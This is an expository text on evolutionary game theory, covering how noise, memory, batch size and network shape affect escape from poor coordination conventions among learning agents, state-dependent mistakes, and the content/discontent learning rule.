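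A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each agent responds to the average behaviour of the population instead of its own four neighbours, and let p be the share who adopt. With a threshold of 0.3, the gain from adopting is then 4(p − 0.3). When the noise is extremely high, agents choose almost at random and half of them adopt. Half is above the 30% threshold, so the gain is positive and more agents adopt as the noise falls. The share is about 92% at a noise level of 1 and more than 99% at 0.5, so the population reaches full coordination without ever entering the trap.

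Now suppose the noise level is 0.3 from the start and nobody adopts at first. The share of adopters rises to about 2.5% and stays there. At the same noise level, nearly everyone adopts if the noise started higher and was then lowered. In a finite population, chance would eventually bring the first population to near-full adoption too, but this could take a very long time.

The method works for any threshold below 1/2, because half of the population adopts at high noise, which is enough to exceed the threshold. Adoption is risk-dominant under the same condition, since risk dominance means being the better choice when partners are equally likely to adopt or not, as they are under pure noise. If the threshold is above 1/2, gradually lowering the noise leads to no adoption, even if everyone was adopting before the noise was raised.

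Annealing also disrupts coordination while the noise is high. Half the agents use each practice, more or less independently of their partners, so about half of all links are mismatches.

### Memory

In fictitious play, an agent records its neighbours' past actions, uses the frequency of each action to predict what they will do next, and plays a best response to that prediction. The agent may weight all past rounds equally or give older rounds less weight. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* compares light and heavy memory and finds that strong memory effects can keep a population from reaching full coordination.

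The effect can be strong. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 0.3 and has seen none of its four neighbours adopt in 100 rounds. Two of them then start adopting in every round. If the agent weights all rounds equally, it adopts after 151 of these new rounds. If each new round makes up 10% of its forecast, it adopts after nine, and if each makes up half, it adopts after two.

Two neighbours who adopt by chance will rarely both continue for 151 rounds, because they lose payoff while they do. A three-round burst of deviations would lead an agent with the shortest of these memories to adopt, but not the other two. Heavy memory therefore keeps agents from responding to the short deviations on which an escape depends. It would also protect full coordination once the population had reached it, because a few rounds of mistakes by two neighbours would not persuade an agent to abandon the better practice.

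### Batch size in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner keeps a score for each action, adjusts the scores according to the payoffs it observes, and chooses actions with higher scores more often. It does not forecast what its neighbours will do. Many such learners collect observations for several rounds before updating, and the number of rounds is the batch size. In Dall'Asta's simulations, learners with small batches escaped from poor equilibria, but those with large batches did not.

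Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, attributes the noise to limited sampling. Between updates, an agent sees only a finite number of its opponents' moves. If the opponents choose partly at random, this sample differs from their average behaviour, usually by more when the sample is smaller. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports that learning becomes fully deterministic in the limit of infinitely large batches of observed moves.

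Suppose each of an agent's four neighbours adopts 10% of the time. On average the agent has 0.4 adopting neighbours, far short of the 1.2 needed to make adopting worthwhile at a threshold of 0.3. In a single round, however, there is about a 5% chance that two or more neighbours adopt and the agent observes that adopting pays. If the agent averages over ten rounds, the chance that the average exceeds 1.2 falls to about 1 in 11,000.

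Before the network study, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny, Dall'Asta and Galla (2011) examined the same effect in several small games and one network game in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*. They compared the batch to a finite population in biology, where chance alone can eventually let one type take over, and estimated how the time to escape depends on batch size.

Engineers often use larger batches to make learning steadier, but in a coordination problem that steadiness can keep the agents at a poor equilibrium. Small batches only magnify randomness already present in the neighbours' behaviour, so they cannot completely replace deliberate deviation. If every neighbour plays B with certainty, a batch of one round contains the same information as a batch of a thousand, and the agent never sees a reason to try A.

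### How far the result reaches

When thresholds are equal, full coordination can be proved stochastically stable using the potential function. Dall'Asta's claim that the dynamics get trapped below full coordination rests instead on approximate methods from the statistical physics of disordered systems, checked by simulation on networks of about 10,000 agents. Such methods usually rely on random networks having few short loops, so that they look like trees locally. Real networks of agents may have many more short loops, for example if agents that share a partner also tend to deal with each other, and small clusters depend on short loops. The simulations also run for a limited time. If a population is still at a poor equilibrium when a simulation stops, this shows only that escape takes longer than the run. With any positive noise under the logit rule, the population would eventually escape.

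*Metastability of the Ising model on random regular graphs at zero temperature* (Dommers, 2014) proves that the trap exists for part of the range. It uses the same magnetic model on a random network in which every point has the same number of neighbours, with a noise rule slightly different from logit. As noise vanishes, the time to get from all down to all up grows exponentially with the number of points. The theorem requires the advantage of "up" to be small, which for agents with four neighbours means a threshold between about 0.49 and 0.5. One step of the proof, a lower bound on the depth of the valley, holds down to about 0.445. With eight or more neighbours per agent, this bound also covers the matching game's threshold of 0.4, but covering 0.3 would take about 70 neighbours. The evidence for the trap at 0.3 with four neighbours therefore still comes from approximation and simulation.

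The more important restriction is that the threshold must be below 1/2. Below that value, full coordination wins in the long run because it is risk-dominant as well as better for everyone. Dall'Asta also ran simulations at a threshold of 0.55, where full coordination is still better for everyone but no longer risk-dominant. With four neighbours, each agent gets 1.8 under full coordination and nothing if nobody adopts. But the potential of full coordination is −0.2 per agent, or −2,000 for a network of 10,000, so the logit rule favours the state without adopters as the noise vanishes.

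When every agent can read the slow message format, the threshold for the fast format is 4/7, or about 0.57, so this is another case of the same kind. In both cases, rare mistakes would take a long time to bring back the worse practice. If everyone adopts at a threshold of 0.55 and a tree-shaped cluster of n agents drops out, the potential changes by −1 − 0.8n. It therefore falls further as the cluster grows, as it does for a cluster of early adopters at lower thresholds. A population on a random network with few short loops can therefore stay at the better practice for a very long time, even where the worse one is stochastically stable.

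## How much noise: the wait for an escape and the cost afterwards

A population in a worse convention eventually leaves it at any positive noise level. More noise shortens the wait but lowers payoffs afterwards, because the agents keep making mistakes after reaching the better convention, and enough mistakes at once take them back to the worse one.

### Why the wait grows so fast

In the group of 11 agents that all revise together, five or more must err in the same period to get from B to A in the matching game. If each agent errs 5% of the time, this happens about once in 8,900 periods. In a group of 101, at least 41 must err at once. A larger group makes more mistakes in total, but the share that errs varies less from one period to the next, so a share above 40% becomes extremely rare. The average waits, in periods, are:

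| Chance that an agent errs | 11 agents, B to A | 11 agents, A to B | 101 agents, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,900 | 4.6 million | 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 360 | 44,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 20% | 20 | 510 | 570,000 |

At an error rate of 5%, the 101 agents would take about four trillion years to leave B, even at a million periods a second.

Under the logit rule, the wait depends on the barrier, which is the total payoff that agents give up through mistakes on the easiest way out of the convention. A mistake that loses an amount L has a probability of roughly exp(−L/noise level). Multiplying the probabilities of successive mistakes adds their losses in the exponent, so the whole route has a probability of roughly exp(−barrier/noise level). The average wait is about the inverse of that probability, exp(barrier/noise level), apart from factors that matter less as the noise falls.

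The 11 agents face a barrier of 5 when they start at B. The exponential is about 150 at a noise level of 1, 22,000 at 0.5 and 485 million at 0.25, since halving the noise level squares it. Among 101 agents, the first to leave B loses 2, the next loses 1.95, and so on down to zero, so the barrier is 41. In a well-mixed population, where everyone deals with everyone else, the barrier is roughly 0.4 per agent, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents.

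Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, argue that a long-run prediction is relevant only if a population of realistic size reaches the predicted state in a reasonable time. They call convergence to a set of states fast if, as the population grows, the average wait to reach the set stays below some fixed bound and the chance of leaving it within any fixed time shrinks to zero.

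### Radius and coradius

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) introduced two measures that connect these waits to stochastic stability. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which best response leads back to it (Norman, 2003, *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*). The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the average wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius as the mistake rate ε falls.

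For 11 agents in the matching game, convention A has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 5, so it passes the test. The method can also replace the rooted trees in Young's marriage example. Joint ownership of property has a radius of 3/8 of one sex and a coradius of 1/4, so it is stochastically stable.

Ellison also showed that change is faster when a population can move in small steps through intermediate conventions. Suppose it takes two mistakes to reach a halfway convention, and two more to move from there either back to the old convention or on to the best one. With a mistake rate of 1%, the wait would be on the order of 100 million periods if all four mistakes had to coincide. But the population can stay at the halfway convention until the next two mistakes occur, which reduces the wait to the order of 10,000 periods. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius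 of each intermediate convention, which leaves 4 − 2 = 2.

Counting mistakes is not enough when some are more likely than others, as under the logit rule. Norman therefore gives each change of state a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. The most likely way out is then the shortest path, which a standard route-finding algorithm can compute.

### Rings and grids

Networks with local links can have such resting points. Suppose agents in the matching game stand in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. If one neighbour plays A, then half of an agent's partners play A, which is above the 40% threshold, so the agent's best response is A. Two adjacent agents that have switched to A therefore both stay with it, and A becomes the best response for the agents on either side of them. The group of A players grows without further mistakes, while a pair of B players among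 A players shrinks. Since this happens in many places at once, a long ring takes no longer than a short one to switch mostly to A.

Glenn Ellison published this result in 1993 and contrasted it with a well-mixed population, where change is very slow. According to Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), Ellison concluded that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts with everyone, while random deviations can determine it when agents interact with a few neighbours. The speed is a drawback in the stag hunt, where hare is the action with the 40% threshold, so on a ring hare hunting spreads from a pair of agents through a population of stag hunters in the same way.

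On a square grid, a group of adopters must reach a certain size before it tends to grow. Take the network model from *Coordination problems on networks revisited* with four neighbours and a threshold of 0.3. Each link between two adopters adds 1 to the potential, and each adopter subtracts 1.2. The best way to build up a block of adopters, one agent at a time, is:

| Adopters | Shape | Links between them | Potential |
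|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single agent | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | Pair | 1 | −1.4 |
| 3 | L-shape | 2 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 2-by-2 square | 4 | −0.8 |
| 5 | Square plus one | 5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 2-by-3 block | 7 | −0.2 |
| 7 | Block plus one | 8 | −0.4 |
| 8 | Block plus two | 10 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3-by-3 square | 12 | 1.2 |

The potential falls to −1.6 and then recovers. Once the square is complete, an agent that starts a new row along one side loses only 0.2, and each agent that fills in the rest of the row gains 0.8. Without noise the block would never grow, because no outsider has two adopting neighbours. Montanari and Saberi describe the same process and note that physicists have long studied it as nucleation.

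The barrier is 1.6 whether the grid has a hundred agents or a million. A larger grid only provides more places where a block can start. At a noise level of 0.2, exp(1.6/0.2) is about 3,000. The barrier in the other direction grows with the size of the grid. On a grid of 10,000 agents that wraps round at the edges, full coordination has a potential of 8,000. The easiest way back to no adoption passes through the same low point of −1.6, so the barrier is 8,001.6. The population can therefore reach the better practice quickly and then keep it practically for ever.

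This advantage weakens as the threshold approaches 1/2, because a block must then be very large before the gain from growth outweighs the penalty for its long boundary. The barrier on the grid is 3.2 at a threshold of 0.4 and 5.8 at 0.45. At a noise level of 0.3, the exponential of the barrier divided by the noise level is about 200 at a threshold of 0.3, 43,000 at 0.4 and 250 million at 0.45.

### The shape of the network

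Montanari and Saberi worked out how the barrier depends on the network when agents follow the logit rule and revise one at a time. If agents have positions in space and link only to others within a fixed distance, the barrier stays bounded however many agents there are. In random networks where everyone has k neighbours, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of agents, provided the advantage of adopting is small enough that the threshold exceeds 1/k. The theorem therefore covers four neighbours with a threshold of 0.3, a case Dommers's theorem does not cover.

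In a large random network of this kind, any group that makes up a small enough fraction of the agents has only slightly more internal links than members. At a threshold of 0.3, the potential is therefore negative when adoption reaches that fraction, by an amount proportional to the number of agents. Adoption must pass through that fraction to spread to everyone.

Montanari and Saberi also added random long-range links to a grid, with a probability inversely proportional to the distance raised to the power r. On a flat grid with r below 2, many of these links are long, and the barrier is again proportional to the number of agents if the advantage of adopting is small enough. When r is 2 or more, the barrier also grows, but the growth they prove is very slow. Adoption spreads across most of the network and then stalls at small, highly connected groups with few links to the outside.

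The number of partners per agent therefore matters less than whether groups have many links to the rest of the network. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, contrast this with disease, which spreads fastest in well-connected networks. They also point out a limit of Montanari and Saberi's method, which lets the noise approach zero. When noise is extremely low, even the first agent takes a very long time to switch, so waits are enormous, including on networks where they do not grow with the population.

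### Noise that is small but not vanishing

Kreindler and Young studied a well-mixed population with a fixed level of noise. At low noise, the share of agents playing A rises slightly from zero and then stops, because too few agents deviate to attract others. More noise raises this resting point until it disappears at a critical noise level. Above that level, the share playing A tends to rise whenever it is below one half. The wait for an escape grows exponentially with the number of agents when noise is below the critical level, but stays bounded when noise is above it.

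When two users of the old practice get 1 each and a mismatch pays nothing, a noise level of at least 1/2 is enough for any improvement, however small. An agent then picks the new practice about 12% of the time when nobody else uses it. A larger improvement needs less noise. In the matching game, where A pays 50% more than B, the critical noise level works out at about 0.73, which corresponds to an initial error rate of about 6%. For a very large population that starts at B, the same equations give:

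| Noise level | Turns per agent until half play A | Final share playing A | Final average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stuck | 2% | 1.91 |
| 0.7 | Stuck | 12% | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 98% | 2.88 |
| 1 | 6 | 94% | 2.64 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 78% | 1.92 |

Agents do best when noise is just above the critical level. Noise of 0.7 is worse than none, since agents make mistakes at B without leaving it. At 0.75 they move from B to A and keep most of the benefit, because the logit rule makes mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose. Abandoning A loses 3 and abandoning B loses 2, so an agent errs about 1.8% of the time when everyone else plays A and 6.5% when everyone else plays B. At 1.5, mistakes cancel the entire gain.

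*Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) gives an upper bound on the average wait for any finite network in which every agent has at least one partner. The bound doesn't depend on the network's size or shape, and it applies if agents start with an error rate of at least 5% and the new practice has a payoff at least 83% higher than the old one. With an error rate of 5% and a gain of 150%, the average wait is fewer than 80 turns per agent. In another example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, people reconsider once a week, and at first they choose the best response nine times out of ten. The technology becomes widespread in less than seven months. The 50% gain in the matching game is too small for the bound to apply at a 5% error rate, but the same method gives a bounded wait on any network if the error rate is at least about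 7%.

Their proof compares the agents with simple imitators. If every agent copied a randomly chosen neighbour, the share of adopters would on average stay the same, so it tends to grow when agents adopt more readily than imitators would. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, turned this idea into a general condition. When a share x of an agent's neighbours have adopted, its probability of adopting must be greater than x times what it would be if all of them had. Their bound covers networks in which influence runs only one way and networks that change over time. If the condition fails, there are networks on which the wait for even a small share of adopters grows without limit as the network gets larger.

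By this condition, a little noise is enough to remove the random-network trap at a threshold of 0.3. At a noise level of 0.2, an agent with no adopting neighbours adopts 0.25% of the time. With one adopter among its four neighbours, it would lose only 0.2 by adopting, and it does so 27% of the time, slightly more often than an imitator would. With two adopters, it adopts 98% of the time. By Kreindler and Young's bound, the average wait until more than half the agents have adopted is at most about 340 turns per agent, however large the network is. Once everyone has adopted, an agent drops out less than once in a million turns, so this much noise does little harm. The guarantee fails below a noise level of about 0.18, because an agent with one adopting neighbour is then less likely to adopt than an imitator.

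If agents instead responded to the average of the whole population, they would still be stuck at 0.3. Having four fixed partners helps because a single adopter makes up a quarter of an agent's neighbourhood.

These theorems have limits. On irregular networks, Kreindler and Young weight each adopter by its number of links, so in a star-shaped network adoption counts as "half" complete when only the central agent has switched. Their results also cover only two practices, with the new one risk-dominant, whereas the bound of Arieli and colleagues extends to several competing innovations. With three or more practices, too much noise can be as harmful as too little, because agents who choose almost at random spread evenly over the options. Ellison and colleagues give a sufficient condition for most agents to settle on the best option. The condition holds for noise levels between about 0.52 and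 1.28 when matching on the best of three practices yields 3, matching on either of the others yields 1, and mismatches yield nothing.

Differences between agents can partly replace noise. Kreindler and Young show that if agents' fixed personal preferences for one practice or the other are suitably spread, a large population behaves as if its members followed the logit rule. Agents from different companies, with different switching costs, might therefore need less added randomness than identical copies of one agent.

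### What permanent noise costs

The logit rule assumes that agents can tell mistakes that lose a lot of payoff from those that lose little. Under a simpler rule, each agent acts at random a fixed share of the time, whatever the payoffs. If that share is 10% and agents pick A or B with equal chance when they act at random, each plays A 95% of the time at convention A. The average payoff is 3 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.05², or about 2.71 instead of 3. If agents act at random 40% of the time, they play A 80% of the time and their average payoff falls to 2, the same as at convention B without noise.

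For the 11 agents in the matching game, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of choices made at random | Average payoff at B | Average payoff at A | Long-run time on A's side | Periods to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.81 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 11,300 |
| 20% | 1.65 | 2.45 | 99.2% | 650 |
| 40% | 1.40 | 2.00 | 96.2% | Never |

The last column shows how long the group needs to recover what it lost compared with staying at B without noise, assuming the escape takes its average time. At 10% noise, each agent loses about 0.19 per period during a wait of 8,900 periods and then gains about 0.71 per period. A group that will run for only a thousand periods should therefore choose 20% over 10%, while one that will run for millions should choose 10%.

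In a large well-mixed population, no fixed rate of random action is satisfactory. The population leaves B promptly only if more than 40% of agents play A by mistake in a typical period, which requires agents to act at random more than 80% of the time. At that rate, the payoff even under convention A is only 1.4. At rates low enough to keep the loss acceptable, the population practically never leaves B.

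If the population starts at a good convention, the noise can only do harm. Suppose 11 agents in the stag hunt all hunt stag and each acts at random 10% of the time. They earn about 2.81 each until five or more err at once, which takes 8,900 periods on average. They then hunt hare and earn about 1.46 each, and the return to stag takes 4.6 million periods. With 101 agents, the fall from stag to hare would take about 10²⁶ periods, so stag is metastable and the noise causes only occasional mismatches. A large population therefore makes a good convention resistant to noise, just as it does a bad one.

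### Lowering the noise over time

Since noise is useful before the escape and harmful afterwards, an obvious remedy is to start with a high noise level and reduce it. Simulated annealing does this, and Dall'Asta's simulations used it on networks. In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved how slowly the noise must fall for the process to end at the best state with a probability approaching one. The sum of exp(−d/T(t)) over all steps t must be infinite, where T(t) is the noise level at step t and d is the depth of the deepest trap, meaning the largest barrier between a state that is only locally best and a better one.

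Each term of this sum is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest trap at that step. If the noise falls too fast, the sum is finite and the population may stay stuck for ever. The usual schedule that meets the condition is T(t) = c/ln(t + 1), with c at least as large as d. When c equals d, the terms are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If c is only half of d, the terms shrink to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 0.64. Hajek's proof uses a slightly different rule for accepting changes, but the logit rule's probabilities are always within a factor of two of that rule's, so the same schedule should apply.

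This schedule lowers the noise extremely slowly. For the 11 agents, d is 5, and the noise level falls to 0.5 after about 22,000 individual revisions and to 0.25 after 485 million. For 101 agents, d is 41, and the noise level is still 2 after 800 million revisions. At that level, the agents earn less than they would at B with no noise.

Faster cooling loses the guarantee, but it can still work when the designer knows the game. In a large well-mixed population playing the matching game, agents could keep the noise level at 1 for about 20 turns each and then drop it to zero. By then more than 90% of them play A, far above the 40% threshold, so the rest switch to A by best response. The agents earn 3 from then on and avoid the losses that permanent noise would cause. In the stag hunt, however, a burst of noise strong enough to dislodge the population would move it from stag to hare. On a network,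 a sudden drop in noise may also leave the agents stuck in a mixture of the two practices.

All of this assumes that the agents raise and lower their noise together, which is difficult without a common clock. If each agent reduces its noise according to the number of turns it has taken, and companies deploy their agents at different times, some agents will play exact best responses while others are still noisy. In a large well-mixed population at B, the exact agents keep playing B until more than 40% of the population plays A. At that threshold A and B have equal payoffs, so a noisy agent plays A half the time whatever its noise level, and below the threshold it does so less often. The noisy agents can therefore carry the population past 40% only if they make up more than 80% of it. If half of the agents have a noise level of 1 and the rest have none, the share playing A stalls at about 9%.

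The companies could solve this by agreeing on a date for the noisy period, but agents that can all act on an agreed date could instead use it to switch to A together, without any noise.

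## How the form of the noise decides which convention wins

Rare mistakes select hare in the stag hunt because a group needs fewer mistakes to leave stag than to leave hare. Counting mistakes works only if agents make them at similar rates in both conventions. If agents deviate much less often when they are doing well, stag can win instead. Anyone who decides when agents deviate can therefore influence which convention they end up with.

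### Bergin and Lipman's objection

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) argues that rare mistakes lead to a definite prediction only under strong assumptions about how often agents make them. How long a population stays at an equilibrium depends on both how many mistakes are needed to leave it and how likely each mistake is.

Young, like Kandori, Mailath and Rob, assumed that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman saw no good reason for this. Most of the literature interprets mistakes as experiments, and agents would surely experiment less when they earn a lot or have long experience. If mistakes are miscalculations, agents should make more of them in complicated situations.

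Bergin and Lipman proved that if mistake rates can differ between states, suitable small rates can bring the population's long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. These outcomes include staying in any one convention and dividing time between conventions in any proportion. The theorem holds for almost any assumption about what agents do when they make mistakes.

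Their example is a stag hunt with different payoffs. Two agents get 8 each from the better convention and 6 each from the worse one. In a mismatch, the agent playing the better action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The better action is the best response only if more than 60% of the others play it, as in the running stag hunt. Suppose agents err with probability ε when the worse action is the best response, and with probability ε to the power a when the better one is. In a large population, the better convention wins if a is above 3/2.

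With 11 hunters, leaving hare still has a resistance of 7, but each of the five mistakes needed to leave stag now has probability ε to the power a, so leaving stag has a resistance of 5a. Stag wins if a is above 1.4. If a is 2 and hare hunters err 5% of the time, stag hunters err 0.25% of the time. The group then leaves hare after 4.6 million periods on average and stag after about 22 billion. The same device can make the worse convention win the matching game if agents err rarely enough when at B.

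Keeping one error rate a fixed fraction of the other does not change which convention wins as mistakes vanish. Hare still wins if stag hunters always err a tenth as often as hare hunters. But the limit is a poor guide here. With 11 hunters, the tenfold difference favours stag as long as hare hunters err more than about 0.37% of the time, and at 0.37% the group would take some 300 trillion periods to leave hare.

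### Costly mistakes and satisfied agents

One reply to Bergin and Lipman is to allow only plausible patterns of mistakes, such as the logit rule's. *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (Van Damme and Weibull, 2002) lets agents choose their own mistake rates. According to Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, agents in this model weigh the payoff they would lose by a mistake against the cost of controlling their actions. They make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. Kolstad argues that this result comes from the agents' focus on payoff losses and does not depend on the control costs.

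In the stag hunt, this reply conflicts with Bergin and Lipman's idea that satisfied agents experiment less. A hunter whose partner conforms loses 1 by deviating from stag and 1.5 by deviating from hare. Under the logit rule with a noise level of 0.5, the hunter deviates 11.9% of the time from stag but only 4.7% of the time from hare, so the rule selects hare. If hunters instead deviate less the more they earn, which is also a reasonable assumption, stag is selected because stag hunters earn 3 and hare hunters 1.5.

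Noise based on losses has the advantage that adding a constant to every payoff does not change it. Suppose instead that each of 11 hunters deviates with probability ε to the power of its current payoff. Leaving stag takes five deviations at a payoff of 3, a resistance of 5 × 3 = 15, and leaving hare takes seven at 1.5, a resistance of 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, so stag wins. Adding 3 to every payoff changes no best response, but the resistances become 5 × 6 = 30 and 7 × 4.5 = 31.5, so hare wins. Noise that depends on satisfaction therefore needs a standard for what counts as a good payoff.

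### How people deviate

Another reply is to measure how people deviate. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed a laboratory experiment in which people played coordination games on networks. In 96% of decisions, people chose the best response to what others had just done. They deviated less often when deviating would lose them more, which broadly supports the logit rule. Deviation rates also varied between individuals and with recent payoffs, in ways that suggested trial and error. Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations clustered in time or in particular parts of the network.

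In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had groups of 20 people play 200 rounds of a game in which everyone wanted to match everyone else, but two subgroups preferred different actions. In one version, 11 players earned 0.57 for matching someone on their preferred action and 0.43 for matching on the other. The other nine had the opposite preference and earned 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. Each player chose one action to use with all 19 others, received the average payoff, and saw a summary of only the previous round.

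More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. Deviations depended on the payoff from the best response, but not on the payoff from the deviation itself. This contradicts the logit rule, under which both payoffs matter. The two subgroups also deviated differently, and deviations became rarer as the game went on. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current state. Such deviations are deliberate attempts to move the group and may matter even more in bargaining.

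The two experiments give different answers on whether the payoff lost by deviating matters, possibly in part because this loss is hard to separate from the payoff of the best response. As more people play an action, it pays more and the alternative pays less, so people who are doing well usually also have more to lose by deviating. Lim and Neary point out that half of the treatments in the network experiment had only six payoff levels, while each of theirs had 80. Neither experiment supports the assumption that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Deviations also became rarer over time, which Bergin and Lipman's model doesn't capture because its deviation rates vary between states but stay fixed over time.

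### Unequal samples and stable miscoordination

Bergin and Lipman's theorem concerns mistakes whose probability shrinks towards zero, so the population still ends up at outcomes that were possible without them. Noise that does not vanish can also create new stable states. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) studies a large population in which agents observe a random sample of the others and play the best response to that sample. If all agents have the same sample size, and it is larger than one, the population ends up at one of the two conventions from almost any starting point. If some agents have small samples and others very large ones, the population can settle in a state where both actions remain in use and agents often fail to coordinate.

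This happens when the small samples are small enough that seeing the better action once makes it the best response. In the matching game, an agent that samples two others and sees one A will choose A, because the average payoff against this sample is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The share of agents with very large samples must also be neither too small nor too large.

Suppose 55% of agents sample two others and the rest know almost exactly what everyone does. Let p be the share playing A. An agent with a small sample sees at least one A with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), while the well-informed agents keep playing B as long as p is below 40%. The share of A players stops changing when 0.55 × p(2 − p) = p, which gives p = 18%. Below this level A spreads among the agents with small samples, and above it A declines. The same calculation for other shares, starting with a few A players, gives:

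| Agents who sample only two others | Final share playing A | Meetings that end in a mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 55% | 18% | 30% | 1.44 |
| 60% | 33% | 44% | 1.22 |
| 65% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |

The agents would all move to A and earn 3 if they all had samples of two, but they would stay at B and earn 2 if they were all well informed. Some mixed groups do worse than either uniform group, because the agents with small samples keep trying A and the others never follow. Software agents could be in this position if some read a complete log of the others' choices and the rest remember only their last two partners.

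Mismatches can be even more common when agents disagree about which convention is better. In one of Arigapudi and colleagues' examples, each of two populations values matching on its own favourite 20 times as much as matching on the other's. Half of each population samples three agents and the other half samples 1,000. In the stable state, 77% of one population and 23% of the other play the first population's favourite, and 65% of meetings end in a mismatch.

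Arigapudi and colleagues found the same effect under the logit rule. Stable miscoordination requires implausibly high noise if all agents have the same noise level, but only moderate noise if their levels differ. Miscoordination of this kind stalled the well-mixed population in which only half of the agents were noisy.

### Content and discontent agents

Designers of software agents can make use of Bergin and Lipman's objection. If mistake rates determine which convention wins, designers can choose rates that favour the better one, for example by making agents explore more when they are dissatisfied. Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao developed a rule of this kind that requires each agent to know only its own actions and payoffs.

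Under this rule, each agent remembers its mood (content or discontent), an action, and the payoff it received when it settled on that action. The designer first scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A content agent repeats its remembered action, except that with probability ε to the power c it tries a different one, where c must be at least the number of agents. A discontent agent picks an action at random in every round.

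After each round, a content agent stays content if its action and payoff match the ones it remembers. In every other case, whatever the agent's current mood, it is content in the next round with probability ε^(1 − payoff), and it then remembers the new action and payoff. Otherwise it is discontent. When ε is 0.01, the probability of being content is 100% after a payoff of 1, 10% after a payoff of 1/2, and 1% after a payoff of 0.

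For two stag hunters, dividing the payoffs by 3 puts them on the required scale. With ε at 0.01, two discontent hunters settle as follows:

| What the hunters do | Scaled payoffs | Chance that each settles | Chance that both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 1 and 1 | 100% and 100% | 100% |
| Both hunt hare | 1/2 and 1/2 | 10% and 10% | 1% |
| One hunts stag, one hunts hare | 0 and 2/3 | 1% and 22% | 0.2% |

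Suppose both hunters are content with hare and one experiments with stag. The experimenter gets 0, while its partner's payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both payoffs have changed, so both hunters must decide whether to settle. When ε is very small, both almost certainly become discontent, even though the partner is now better off. They then act at random until they happen to hunt stag together, when both settle immediately. They could settle on hare first, but this is much less likely.

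If both hunters are content with stag, one experiment is again enough to upset them, because it lowers the experimenter's payoff to 2/3 and its partner's to 0. They then search in the same way and usually return to stag. They move to hare only if both settle for a payoff of 1/2.

When c is 2, moving from hare to stag takes one experiment, so its resistance is 2. Moving from stag to hare takes one experiment and two unlikely decisions to settle, so its resistance is 2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3. Stag is therefore stochastically stable. When ε is 0.01, the two hunters spend about 94% of the time content with stag and about 4% content with hare.

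In general, one experiment is enough to disturb any settled state, but the states differ in how readily the agents settle into them again. All n agents settle together with probability ε to the power (n − total payoff), so they are most likely to return to the state with the highest total payoff, which makes that state hard to leave for good. Zhang and colleagues report that the stochastically stable outcomes are exactly those with the highest total payoff, provided that the game is "interdependent".

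A game is interdependent if any group of agents that leaves someone out can always change the payoff of at least one outsider by changing its own actions. Without this condition, one agent's discontent might never spread to the others. The running stag hunt satisfies it, because each hunter's payoff depends on what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version does not, because its hare hunters get 1 whatever the other does. If one of two hare hunters in that version tries stag, its partner's payoff stays the same, so the partner remains content. The pair can reach stag only if the partner also experiments, and as ε vanishes, hare wins again. A perfect adapter between message formats would cause the same problem, because an agent using the slow format would earn 2 whatever its partner used.

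### Limits of the content/discontent rule

The rule is extremely slow in large groups. Experiments must be at least as rare as ε to the power of the number of agents, so that agents never experiment more often than a group settles. With ε at 0.1 and a million rounds a second, 11 agents would wait about two and a half hours before any of them experimented, and 20 agents would wait about 160,000 years. Lowering ε strengthens the preference for the best outcome but makes these waits longer.

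The rule adds payoffs together, so they must also be on a common scale. In Young's marriage example, a couple gets a total of 6 under each of the three property conventions, so the rule ranks them equally. If the designer counted women's payoffs double, the totals would be 7 when men own everything, 9 under joint ownership and 11 when women own everything, and the rule would select the last. Companies that measure their agents' success in different units would first have to agree on how to convert between those units.

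The agents must also follow the rule honestly. An agent that prefers a different outcome could keep acting at random until that outcome comes up. This temptation is stronger when the selected outcome is not an equilibrium. Suppose a hare hunter got 4 instead of 2 when paired with a stag hunter. Hunting stag together would still give the highest total payoff, 6, so the rule would select it, but each hunter could gain 1 by switching to hare.

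### Trial and error

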